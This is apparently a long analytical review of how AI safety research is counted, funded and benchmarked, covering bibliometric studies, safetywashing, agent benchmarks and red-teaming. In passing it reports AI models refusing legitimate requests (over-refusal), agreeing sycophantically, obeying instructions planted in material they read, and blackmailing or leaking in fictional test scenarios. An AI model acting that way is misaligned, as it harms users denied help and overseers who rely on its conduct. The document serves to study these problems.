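Funding is also hard to compare between countries. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, but the gap is larger in Mint's figures. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, more than eight times CAISI's $10 million. The two publications may have used different years or different definitions of the budget. Dividing the £240 million by CAISI's $10 million gives a ratio of about 31 at the same exchange rate, but this appears to compare several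 years of British funding with one year of American funding.

A useful comparison of spending on AI safety would need a list of individual awards, with the amount paid each year and a description of the work. Researchers could then classify every award under one stated definition and count jointly funded projects only once. They would still have to decide how to classify a study of jailbreaks in hospital chatbots, which one funder might record as safety, another as security and a third as health care.

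## What gets counted and published as safety research

Papers are easier to count than grants because their titles and abstracts are public. But counting safety papers still requires a definition of safety, and different definitions give very different totals.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

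The study scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. The study scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and then analyzed the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

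Of the ties between co-authors, 83.1 percent joined two people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller describe these as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but they scored 51 percent of the authors as mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, since it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The ties that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side. Many ties within each side probably do too.

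Of the co-author ties, 83 percent join people on the same side, compared with about half if the labels were random. This comparison exaggerates the separation between the sides because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Writing a safety paper together raises both authors' safety scores, so co-authors tend to get the same label even if nobody prefers to work with their own side. A fairer test would label the two authors in each tie using only the papers they wrote without each other.

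Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two groups. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and measured how many of these chains pass through the most connected authors. They then repeated the calculation on two kinds of randomised network.

| Share of shortest chains between safety and ethics | Through the top 1% of authors | Through the top 5% of authors |
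|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same ties, safety and ethics labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Ties rearranged, but each author keeps the same number | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of *papers*, but the table attributes them to 5 percent of authors. More importantly, the top 1 percent of authors carried 58 percent of the chains with the real "safety" and "ethics" labels, and still carried 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. Only about five percentage points are therefore specific to the divide between safety and ethics. Most of the rest reflects how much this research network depends on a few prolific authors, whatever they study.

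Comparison with shuffled labels also weakens the claim that links between the groups are unusually fragile. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 5 percent fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly further, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent.

The distance between authors in the coauthorship network is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is even lower, at 15.0 percent, so part of the distance may come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups. None of these figures measures who reads whom, and a safety researcher could regularly use ideas from ethics papers without ever writing one with an ethicist.

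### The growth in safety papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether safety research deals with racism, especially against Black people. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. After a second, more detailed pass, they had 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

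The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). By then they had overtaken ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. About 11 percent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one AI developers use to decide which risks require action. Under this definition, protecting a language model from attack counts as safety research, while the same work on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research.

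This rule could account for some of the growth. Suppose a laboratory published ten papers on attacking image classifiers in 2020 and ten on attacking chatbots in 2025. It would go from zero safety papers to ten, although it had done similar work throughout. Silva and Oduro's findings fit this explanation. Work on attacking, testing or restricting models grew from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers, while work on understanding them fell from 56 to 33 percent. Adding the reliability papers to the safety papers in every year would show how much of the growth remains.

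The gap in mentions of harm also depends on definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics papers should mention it. They also do not count an abstract as mentioning harm if it mentions only catastrophic risk, although a catastrophe would kill people. So the 11 percent is closer to the share of safety papers that mention more ordinary harm. Their figures on methods avoid this problem. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated scores, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers, and about 1 percent study people, compared with about 10 percent of ethics papers.

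Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that it is "partly true by construction" that research on race falls under ethics, because their rules usually classify work on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore offer three measures that they consider independent of this classification.

How often safety papers mention race isn't really independent evidence, because the classification rules had already moved most papers on bias out of the safety class. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

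The third measure is where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the papers on race but only 2.5 percent of all papers. That result doesn't depend on which papers count as safety research, though Silva and Oduro searched for papers on race only among those they had classed as safety or ethics.

To check the labels, the researchers had a second language model classify a sample. The two models agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper. Most papers met this criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement score after correcting for this was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one researcher reviewed 34 disagreements, she sided with the original model in 29. Errors of this size could change the totals, but they can't explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

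### Five papers under three definitions

Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly, including robustness and reliability in general. Their keywords range from "jailbreaking" to "testing" and "validation". They also list Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, the conference on attacks against AI models, among their safety and ethics conferences. They kept 112 of its 130 papers, although they told their language model that defence against traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety. Keeping these papers shows that Roytburg and Miller treat much of AI security as part of safety or ethics, though leaving them out would change little because they are less than 2 percent of the total.

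Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that were in both collections. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro put 27 percent under safety, 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics. The two studies agreed much more often about ethics, where 81 percent of the papers kept the same label.

The table classifies five invented papers by the written rules of both studies and by the engineers' definition of safety, which covers injury and damage to property or the environment. A question mark means the case is doubtful.

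| Invented paper | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Safety for an engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign fool a car's camera | Safety | Reliability | Yes, because of crashes |
| A trick makes a chatbot repeat patients' records | Ethics, as privacy (?) | Safety | No, unless the leak leads to an injury |
| A triage tool misses more heart attacks in women | Ethics | Ethics | Yes, because of the injuries |
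| A small language model turns out to store numbers in a circle | Safety | Safety | No |
| Pharmacists fail to catch some of a chatbot's wrong doses | Neither, as an application of AI to medicine (?) | Reliability (?) | Yes |

Two of the five papers would count as safety research under each study's criteria, but only the paper about numbers would count under both. An engineer would count three and exclude the paper about numbers, because nobody could get hurt. She would probably consider the pharmacist paper the clearest example of safety research, yet it might not meet either study's criteria. These examples are meant to expose the differences, so disagreements would be less common with real papers, but the comparison of 4,317 papers shows that the differences are still large.

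### Two more ways to draw the boundary

The choice of search terms can also make safety research look much closer to engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works, then narrowed the 2,783 candidates to 383 by reading them. The search ended in November 2023, so it misses most of the recent growth.

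Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and it included work on machines that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is broader than existential risk and continues older work on the safety of technology.

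The search favours that conclusion. The word "robust" brings in many statistics papers, while the focus on peer review leaves out the Alignment Forum and similar websites where people discuss existential risk, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their 383 papers show that much peer-reviewed work on present systems can reasonably count as safety, but not how the whole field divides its time. They also excluded papers too specific to one application, which is sensible in a review of general methods. But this would probably exclude the pharmacist study, and engineers think safety depends on that kind of detail.

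A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used a different boundary. It counted all 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences as ethics, and 1,780 papers from the earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers as safety. The ethics group would therefore exclude a paper on racial bias from a large machine-learning conference, although Silva and Oduro found about two-thirds of ethics papers outside the ethics conferences.

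A language model rated how far each safety or ethics paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It put 95.4 percent of the papers in a group that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a researcher teaching a robot not to fall over may have no reason to discuss ethics. Many papers in the group mention the other field in passing. Overall, about 40 percent of the safety papers and 25 percent of the ethics papers refer to the other field at least once.

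The 95.4 percent figure also has no baseline comparable to the shuffled labels. Most papers on translation probably don't discuss computer vision either, but that doesn't mean there is a schism between them. The few papers that do engage with the other field are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. The 59 papers that tried to connect the two fields often dealt with moral reasoning or how to train models on human preferences, but none dealt with robustness against attack.

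### What companies publish

Companies that build AI models publish some of their safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigns each paper to one category.

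The largest category, 39 percent of the papers, was about better ways to train models on human judgements. Another 24 percent studied what happens inside a model, 13 percent dealt with robustness and 11 percent with tests for dangerous abilities. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or on controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. Each paper had only one category, so the count could have missed papers that covered these topics as a secondary subject.

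*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defined safety research more broadly than Delaney and colleagues did, to include what happens after a company releases a model. A study of how a hospital's chatbot performs on the wards would count under the broader definition but not under Delaney and colleagues'. The paper found 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and published much less than the universities on ethics and bias.

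Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4 percent of companies' papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527, after dividing each paper between its authors' institutions) cover high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The figure for universities is 6 percent. Both percentages include papers unrelated to safety in the total, so they are not shares of safety research.

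The gap is wider in medicine, where universities published about six papers for each one from a company, compared with just over two for generative AI as a whole. This comparison depends on a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The listed medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and doses.

Neither study covers everything companies release. Strauss and colleagues leave out system cards, and Delaney and colleagues count only papers, so neither would count Anthropic's 200-page system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Strauss and colleagues also note that their citation totals appear to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did count had fewer than 18,000 citations in total.

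### What a low count can mean

In their safety class, Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers (1.3 percent) on biological risk, dangerous abilities, deceptive models and the control of untrusted models. They consider this surprising for a field that emphasises catastrophe. But they excluded preprints, workshops and industry reports, where much of this research appears. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reports tests of skills useful for chemical and biological weapons.

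Some researchers also have good reasons to publish little. A detailed paper on how a model helps people make a virus could also help people make one, and a company may not want attackers to know how its safeguards work. Delaney and colleagues add more ordinary reasons, such as protecting a commercial advantage or not wanting to write a paper. A topic can also seem to have little research because researchers haven't agreed on a name for it or study it under another one.

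To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues asked what companies stood to gain from each topic through reputation, regulation or more useful products. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and small models built to misbehave so researchers can test remedies on them. They left out controlling untrusted models, which also had no papers, presumably because they expected companies to have more reason to work on it.

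Publication counts are most useful when researchers apply the same rules to the same conferences every year. They can then see whether a subject is growing there, which methods its authors use and whether the work appears only at specialist meetings. For example, Silva and Oduro found that about 1 percent of safety papers study people, which could lead a conference to look for more reviewers who understand such studies.

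The number of papers on a subject doesn't show how much research it needs, because a hard question can take far more papers to answer than a narrow technical one. A funder would also need to know how much harm is at stake and whether more research could reduce it. If machine-learning conferences publish few studies of pharmacists and chatbots, the funder should search medical journals before concluding that nobody is doing them.

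## What a safety evaluation measures

To know how much harm is at stake, a funder needs measurements of AI systems as well as counts of papers. Each notion of safety requires a different measurement, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### A test for each notion

| Notion | What to measure | What the testers must state |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk sense of safety** | How often the system harms people, and how badly | Who uses it, for what, and with which checks |
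| **Intent sense of safety** | How often it keeps to a written specification | The specification |
| **AI security** | How often an attacker succeeds | The attacker's budget |
| **Fairness** | How errors or harm differ between affected groups | The groups, and which differences matter |

Testers have to study a system in use to measure the harm it does. A clinic, for example, can have doctors review real consultations, count the system's wrong answers and find out which ones reached a patient. Testers can't learn this from a set of exam questions, because it leaves out the staff who might catch a wrong answer first. They can check whether the system meets a specification before release, by giving it tasks and comparing what it does with what the specification allows.

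An attacker's budget covers her time, money, number of tries and knowledge of the system. A success rate means little without it.

Comparing error rates between groups of people reveals only some ethical problems. It would not show that a company had trained its system on an illustrator's drawings without asking her, because failing to ask does not change any group's error rate.

### What one score hides

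The figures in this example are invented. A chain of clinics uses an AI medical assistant in 40,000 consultations a year, 30,000 with patients who speak fluent English and 10,000 with patients who speak little. Doctors review every consultation afterwards. The clinics also test the assistant on a benchmark of harmful requests, such as to forge a prescription, and hire someone to attack it using up to 25 messages per trial.

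| Invented figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors in all 40,000 consultations | 80 (0.2%) |
| Errors with fluent English speakers | 30 in 30,000 (0.1%) |
| Errors with patients who speak little English | 50 in 10,000 (0.5%) |
| Errors that cause serious harm | 4 (one error in 20) |
| Harmful requests refused on the benchmark | 98% |
| Trials in which the attacker succeeds | 40% |

Four patients a year suffer serious harm, or one in 10,000 consultations. That is a small number to judge by, because the clinics could see two cases one year and seven the next by chance, even with the same assistant. Four cases also can't show whether serious harm falls more heavily on one group, though 80 errors are enough to show that errors do.

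Patients who speak little English are five times as likely as other patients to get a wrong answer. If the assistant were as accurate for them as for the others, they would get 10 wrong answers instead of 50, and the total would fall by half. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of patients. With the same assistant, a clinic with equal numbers from each group would see errors in 0.3 percent of consultations.

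The high refusal rate is compatible with the high attack success rate because the benchmark sends each request only once, while an attacker can send many messages. If each message has an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 25 messages succeeds in about 40 percent of trials (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40).

Suppose the vendor averages three results: 99.8 percent of consultations without an error, 98 percent of harmful requests refused and 60 percent of attacks resisted. The assistant gets a "safety score" of 85.9. A rival assistant makes ten times as many errors, so it seriously harms 40 patients a year instead of four. It refuses the same 98 percent of harmful requests and resists 61.8 percent of attacks, so its score is also 85.9.

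The average gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack resistance, although here 1.8 points of accuracy amount to 36 serious injuries. The score also omits the gap between the two groups of patients. A buyer could use such a score to rule out the worst products, but not to choose between these two.

Developers do combine different qualities in this way. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reproduces a chart from a 2022 Anthropic paper that merges helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single accuracy score.

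### How to detect safetywashing

A score can also go up for reasons that have little to do with safety. If a developer trains a larger model and the model does better on a "safety" benchmark, the improvement may come from its greater general ability. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is *safetywashing*. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for benchmarks that make this easy:

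1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general capability, which cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by giving each an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that spreads the models out most widely. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation between chat models, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
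4. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

In symbols, the capability score of model *i* is:

cᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼ × zᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark *j*, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. With only two benchmarks whose scores rise together, the weights are equal, so the capability score is the sum of the two standardised scores multiplied by a constant.

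The agreement between rankings is *Spearman's correlation*. Suppose four models come first, second, third and fourth on capability, and first, second, fourth and third on safety. Each of the last two models is one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages and call anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

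| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| **ETHICS** | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
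| **Human jailbreaks** | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| **Sycophancy** | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| **WMDP, biosecurity** | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. On those with a negative correlation, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation sometimes depended on the exact test. Resistance to older attacks that alter the wording of a question mostly rose with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. Knowledge of what is ethical also rose with capability, while good behavior in MACHIAVELLI's games did not.

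Even the scoring formula can turn a safety benchmark into a capability benchmark. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. In a hypothetical example, model A is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, while model B is right 95 percent of the time but always reports 80 percent. Only A is well calibrated. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.07, so B scores better because it is more accurate. The root mean square calibration error, which removes the effect of accuracy, would be a perfect 0 for A and 0.15 for B. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

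Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for reporting scores on certain questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety result. The text of these questions gives the answer, so they test reading ability, and scores on them had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" blames safetywashing partly on public relations and partly on researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants. It adds that people tend to accept research as safety research if a safety team publishes it. These explanations are plausible, but the paper's correlations between safety benchmarks and capability are not evidence for them, since a benchmark can track capability without anyone meaning to mislead.

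### When a capability gain prevents harm

A hospital may not care how an improvement is classified in a correlation table. If a more knowledgeable model halves the number of wrong doses, fewer patients bleed, so safety improves in the sense of reduced risk.

Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but argue that overall risk may not fall, because greater capability also makes a model more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They cite the WMDP results, which show correlations below −80 percent for biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink anyway as models grow.

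This answer shows that a capability gain doesn't always reduce risk, but it doesn't show that capability gains usually fail to. In the clinics, a better model might cut the number of patients seriously harmed each year from four to two, while also giving a poisoner better advice. To work out the net effect, an evaluator would need to know how many poisoners ask the model and what they could have found elsewhere. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge can't measure either of these.

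A benchmark can still measure safety when its scores correlate highly with general capability. If experienced surgeons lose fewer patients, the death rate still measures how safe their patients are. But the correlation does mean that a developer can't use a better score as evidence of special effort on safety. Ren and colleagues want to define safety research as work on goals that are measurably separable from general capability. That definition is useful for deciding who deserves a safety grant, but it would exclude the work of an engineer who prevents injuries by making a dosing model more accurate.

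Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. The correlations in the table are for models from 2024 or earlier and can change. The researchers suspect that some older benchmarks for resisting attacks measured something distinct from capability in earlier models and came to correlate with it later.

### Later results from AI agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can rely on a single safety benchmark. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge has a model judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

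AgentDojo produced results for only five models, but 18 models completed the other three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently:

| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Attacks resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful work left undone (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| **o3-mini** | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| **Mistral Large** | 50% | 81% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of the task the agent finishes, whether or not it refuses. A model too weak to do the harm can therefore look as safe as one that refuses.

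The link with capability depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the same answers. The share of harmless records a model recognised correlated at only 0.16 with its result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they averaged that share with the share of unsafe records recognised, the correlation rose to 0.71.

Models with more knowledge also completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60), but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). This supports Ren and colleagues' claim that greater capability doesn't improve every kind of behaviour.

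Small samples can mislead in this kind of research. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The individual figures in "Safetywashing" also deserve some caution because they rest on a couple of dozen chat models.

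### Refusal and over-refusal

Many safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests, which rewards a model that refuses everything. Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in R-Judge, where 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are correct. R-Judge's official score, called F₁, combines those two figures:

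F₁ = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program would get 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin, on a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records.

Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench therefore measure *over-refusal*, the needless refusal of requests, often harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones. A nurse treating an overdose may need to know how much of a drug is fatal, and a poisoner might ask in the same words. If the clinics' assistant refused 3 percent of legitimate consultations, 1,200 patients a year would get no answer, but its score for refusing harmful requests would still be 98 percent. Some of these patients would ask a doctor instead and others would go without help, so over-refusal can also cause injuries that a refusal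 benchmark doesn't count.

Even a model's refusals of harmful requests may not reflect a single tendency. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this on HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages scores on five benchmarks, four of which concern harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed an average of 92 to 94 percent of the items, so the results hardly distinguish one model from another. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67 percent, still separates them.

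HarmBench mixes direct requests for harmful help, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If models differed only in a general tendency to refuse, one number for each model, together with the difficulty of each item, should predict which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues set aside a fifth of the answers given by 81 models and tried to predict them from the rest. When they gave each model a separate number for each kind of request, their predictions assigned the true result a typical probability of about 77 percent, compared with about 72 percent for the best method that used one number per model.

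The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model can recite a song depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with its willingness to help a poisoner. Two invented models show what this does to the total:

| Invented results on HarmBench's 398 usable items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 298) | 268 | 168 |
| Copyright items passed (of 100) | 0 | 100 |
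| Total passed | 268 (67%) | 268 (67%) |

Without the copyright items, separate numbers for direct requests and scenarios still predicted better than a single number, but the gain was smaller. Stewart and colleagues do not claim that the two numbers measure distinct traits. Their results also depend on using two language models as judges and counting an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

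Five researchers worked on both "Safetywashing" and HarmBench, and they used HarmBench to show that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't simply track capability. A benchmark can be largely independent of capability and still mix several kinds of behaviour. "Safetywashing" also warns that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

### What red-teaming tests

AnthropicRedTeam, one of the three HELM benchmarks that most models now pass, is a fixed set of prompts. In computer security, red-teaming means staging an attack on an organisation, but AI developers usually use the term to mean searching for a model's harmful outputs. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would describe this better, because the testers are looking for unusual inputs that make the model fail.

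The two exercises would measure different things at the clinics. A security red team might secretly change a dose in the drug database and find that the staff take nine hours to notice. An AI red team might find that the assistant writes a forged prescription after 12 messages. Fixing the assistant would not necessarily help the staff notice an intruder sooner.

Reusing old attack prompts as a benchmark lets people compare models with little effort, but a fixed list cannot adapt to a model's refusals the way a human attacker would. Developers can also train their models on published prompts, so a high pass rate may mean only that a model resists old attacks.

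A vendor who says its product has been red-teamed could mean that testers staged an attack on the company, searched for bad answers or ran through a saved list of prompts. A buyer needs to know what the testers attacked, how many tries they had and whether anyone was supposed to detect the attack.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, has tried to set a common standard for testing chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of the resulting benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law.

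Testers send the chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. Some of the prompts are available for practice, and others stay hidden. A group of specially trained language models then labels whether each answer violates a written standard, and people check a small share of the labels. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

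This mainly tests adherence to a specification, but the specification is shared, so a developer can't improve its grade by relaxing its own content policy. The separate grades also help, because a clinic has more reason to worry about health advice than about copyright.

AILuminate would still not measure most of what the clinics need to know. It is not designed to count wrong answers to the ordinary questions that led to the 80 errors. Each test in version 1.0 is one prompt and one answer, so it can't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying for 25 messages. It covered only American English at first, and Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias as a possible future addition, so a system could get a high grade despite a fivefold gap between patients.

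Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge such limits and state that no evaluation can guarantee safety. They had reason to be careful because, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of version 0.5 had found a series of problems with it that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems for version 1.0 and found many more. But the warnings are in the technical report, and a customer who sees only "Excellent" in an advertisement won't read them.

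### From benchmark scores to harm

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found similar gaps across the field. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a definition of safety based on preventing or reducing harm:

| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks that its designers defined in advance | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail results | 79% |
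| Uses single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 68% |
| Distinguishes between degrees of harm | 17% (36 benchmarks) |
| Gives a principled reason for those degrees | 7% (14 benchmarks) |

Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and say the counts indicate trends. The pattern is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure safety in the risk sense, because a pass-or-fail result leaves out severity and a failure rate on chosen prompts isn't the likelihood of harm in use.

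They suggest a simple correction for how often people really make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of the test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations, so Yu and colleagues estimate that the model would fail to refuse about seven of them in every 100,000 requests, against one for self-harm. One answer about self-harm may still do more damage than seven hateful or toxic ones, so an estimate of risk also needs a measure of severity.

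Suppose one in 1,000 of the clinics' requests is harmful, or 40 a year. An assistant that refuses 98 percent of them would answer about one. If nobody tries again after a refusal, these requests may pose less risk to the clinics than the 80 ordinary errors.

Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health that accounts for how many people use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations as Claude. The burden figures are rough estimates of exposure to poor answers, not counts of injured teenagers.

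Dividing the burden by the number of conversations reverses the order, and Claude Sonnet 5's figure is then roughly one and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot for her son would want the figure per conversation.

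## Proposals for using the word

A regulator and a parent who ask how safe a chatbot is may need different figures. To deal with this, some researchers would let "AI safety" cover all harm from AI, while others would restrict it to injuries or to catastrophes. A third group cares less about the word and wants people to manage safety and security together, or to say each time which kind of safety they mean.

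### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They suspect that many researchers would accept this definition if asked but work as though a narrower one were true. Their method is *conceptual engineering*, which means asking which concept would serve people best, whatever they mean by the word now. The argument has three premises:

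1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what makes the field's typical projects a single field, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The broad definition explains the field better than any narrower or wider one.
3. The broad definition also does more to reduce harm than the alternatives.

It follows that the broad definition is the best one.

They support the second premise by pointing out how varied the field already is. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs share little except the aim of preventing harm. A definition limited to catastrophes from future systems would exclude much of the technical work, because researchers mostly experiment on present models and their methods don't depend on how bad the harm is. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions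 because it learned from text containing both. A definition limited to engineering would exclude the philosopher. A wider definition would let in projects that have nothing to do with harm, and it is hard to see what the field's projects would then have in common.

This premise depends on which projects count as typical. Someone who thinks AI safety is about extinction would leave out ordinary accidents, and an engineer might leave out philosophical work. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions also have a common origin, but that is a better reason for two groups to read each other's papers than to share a name.

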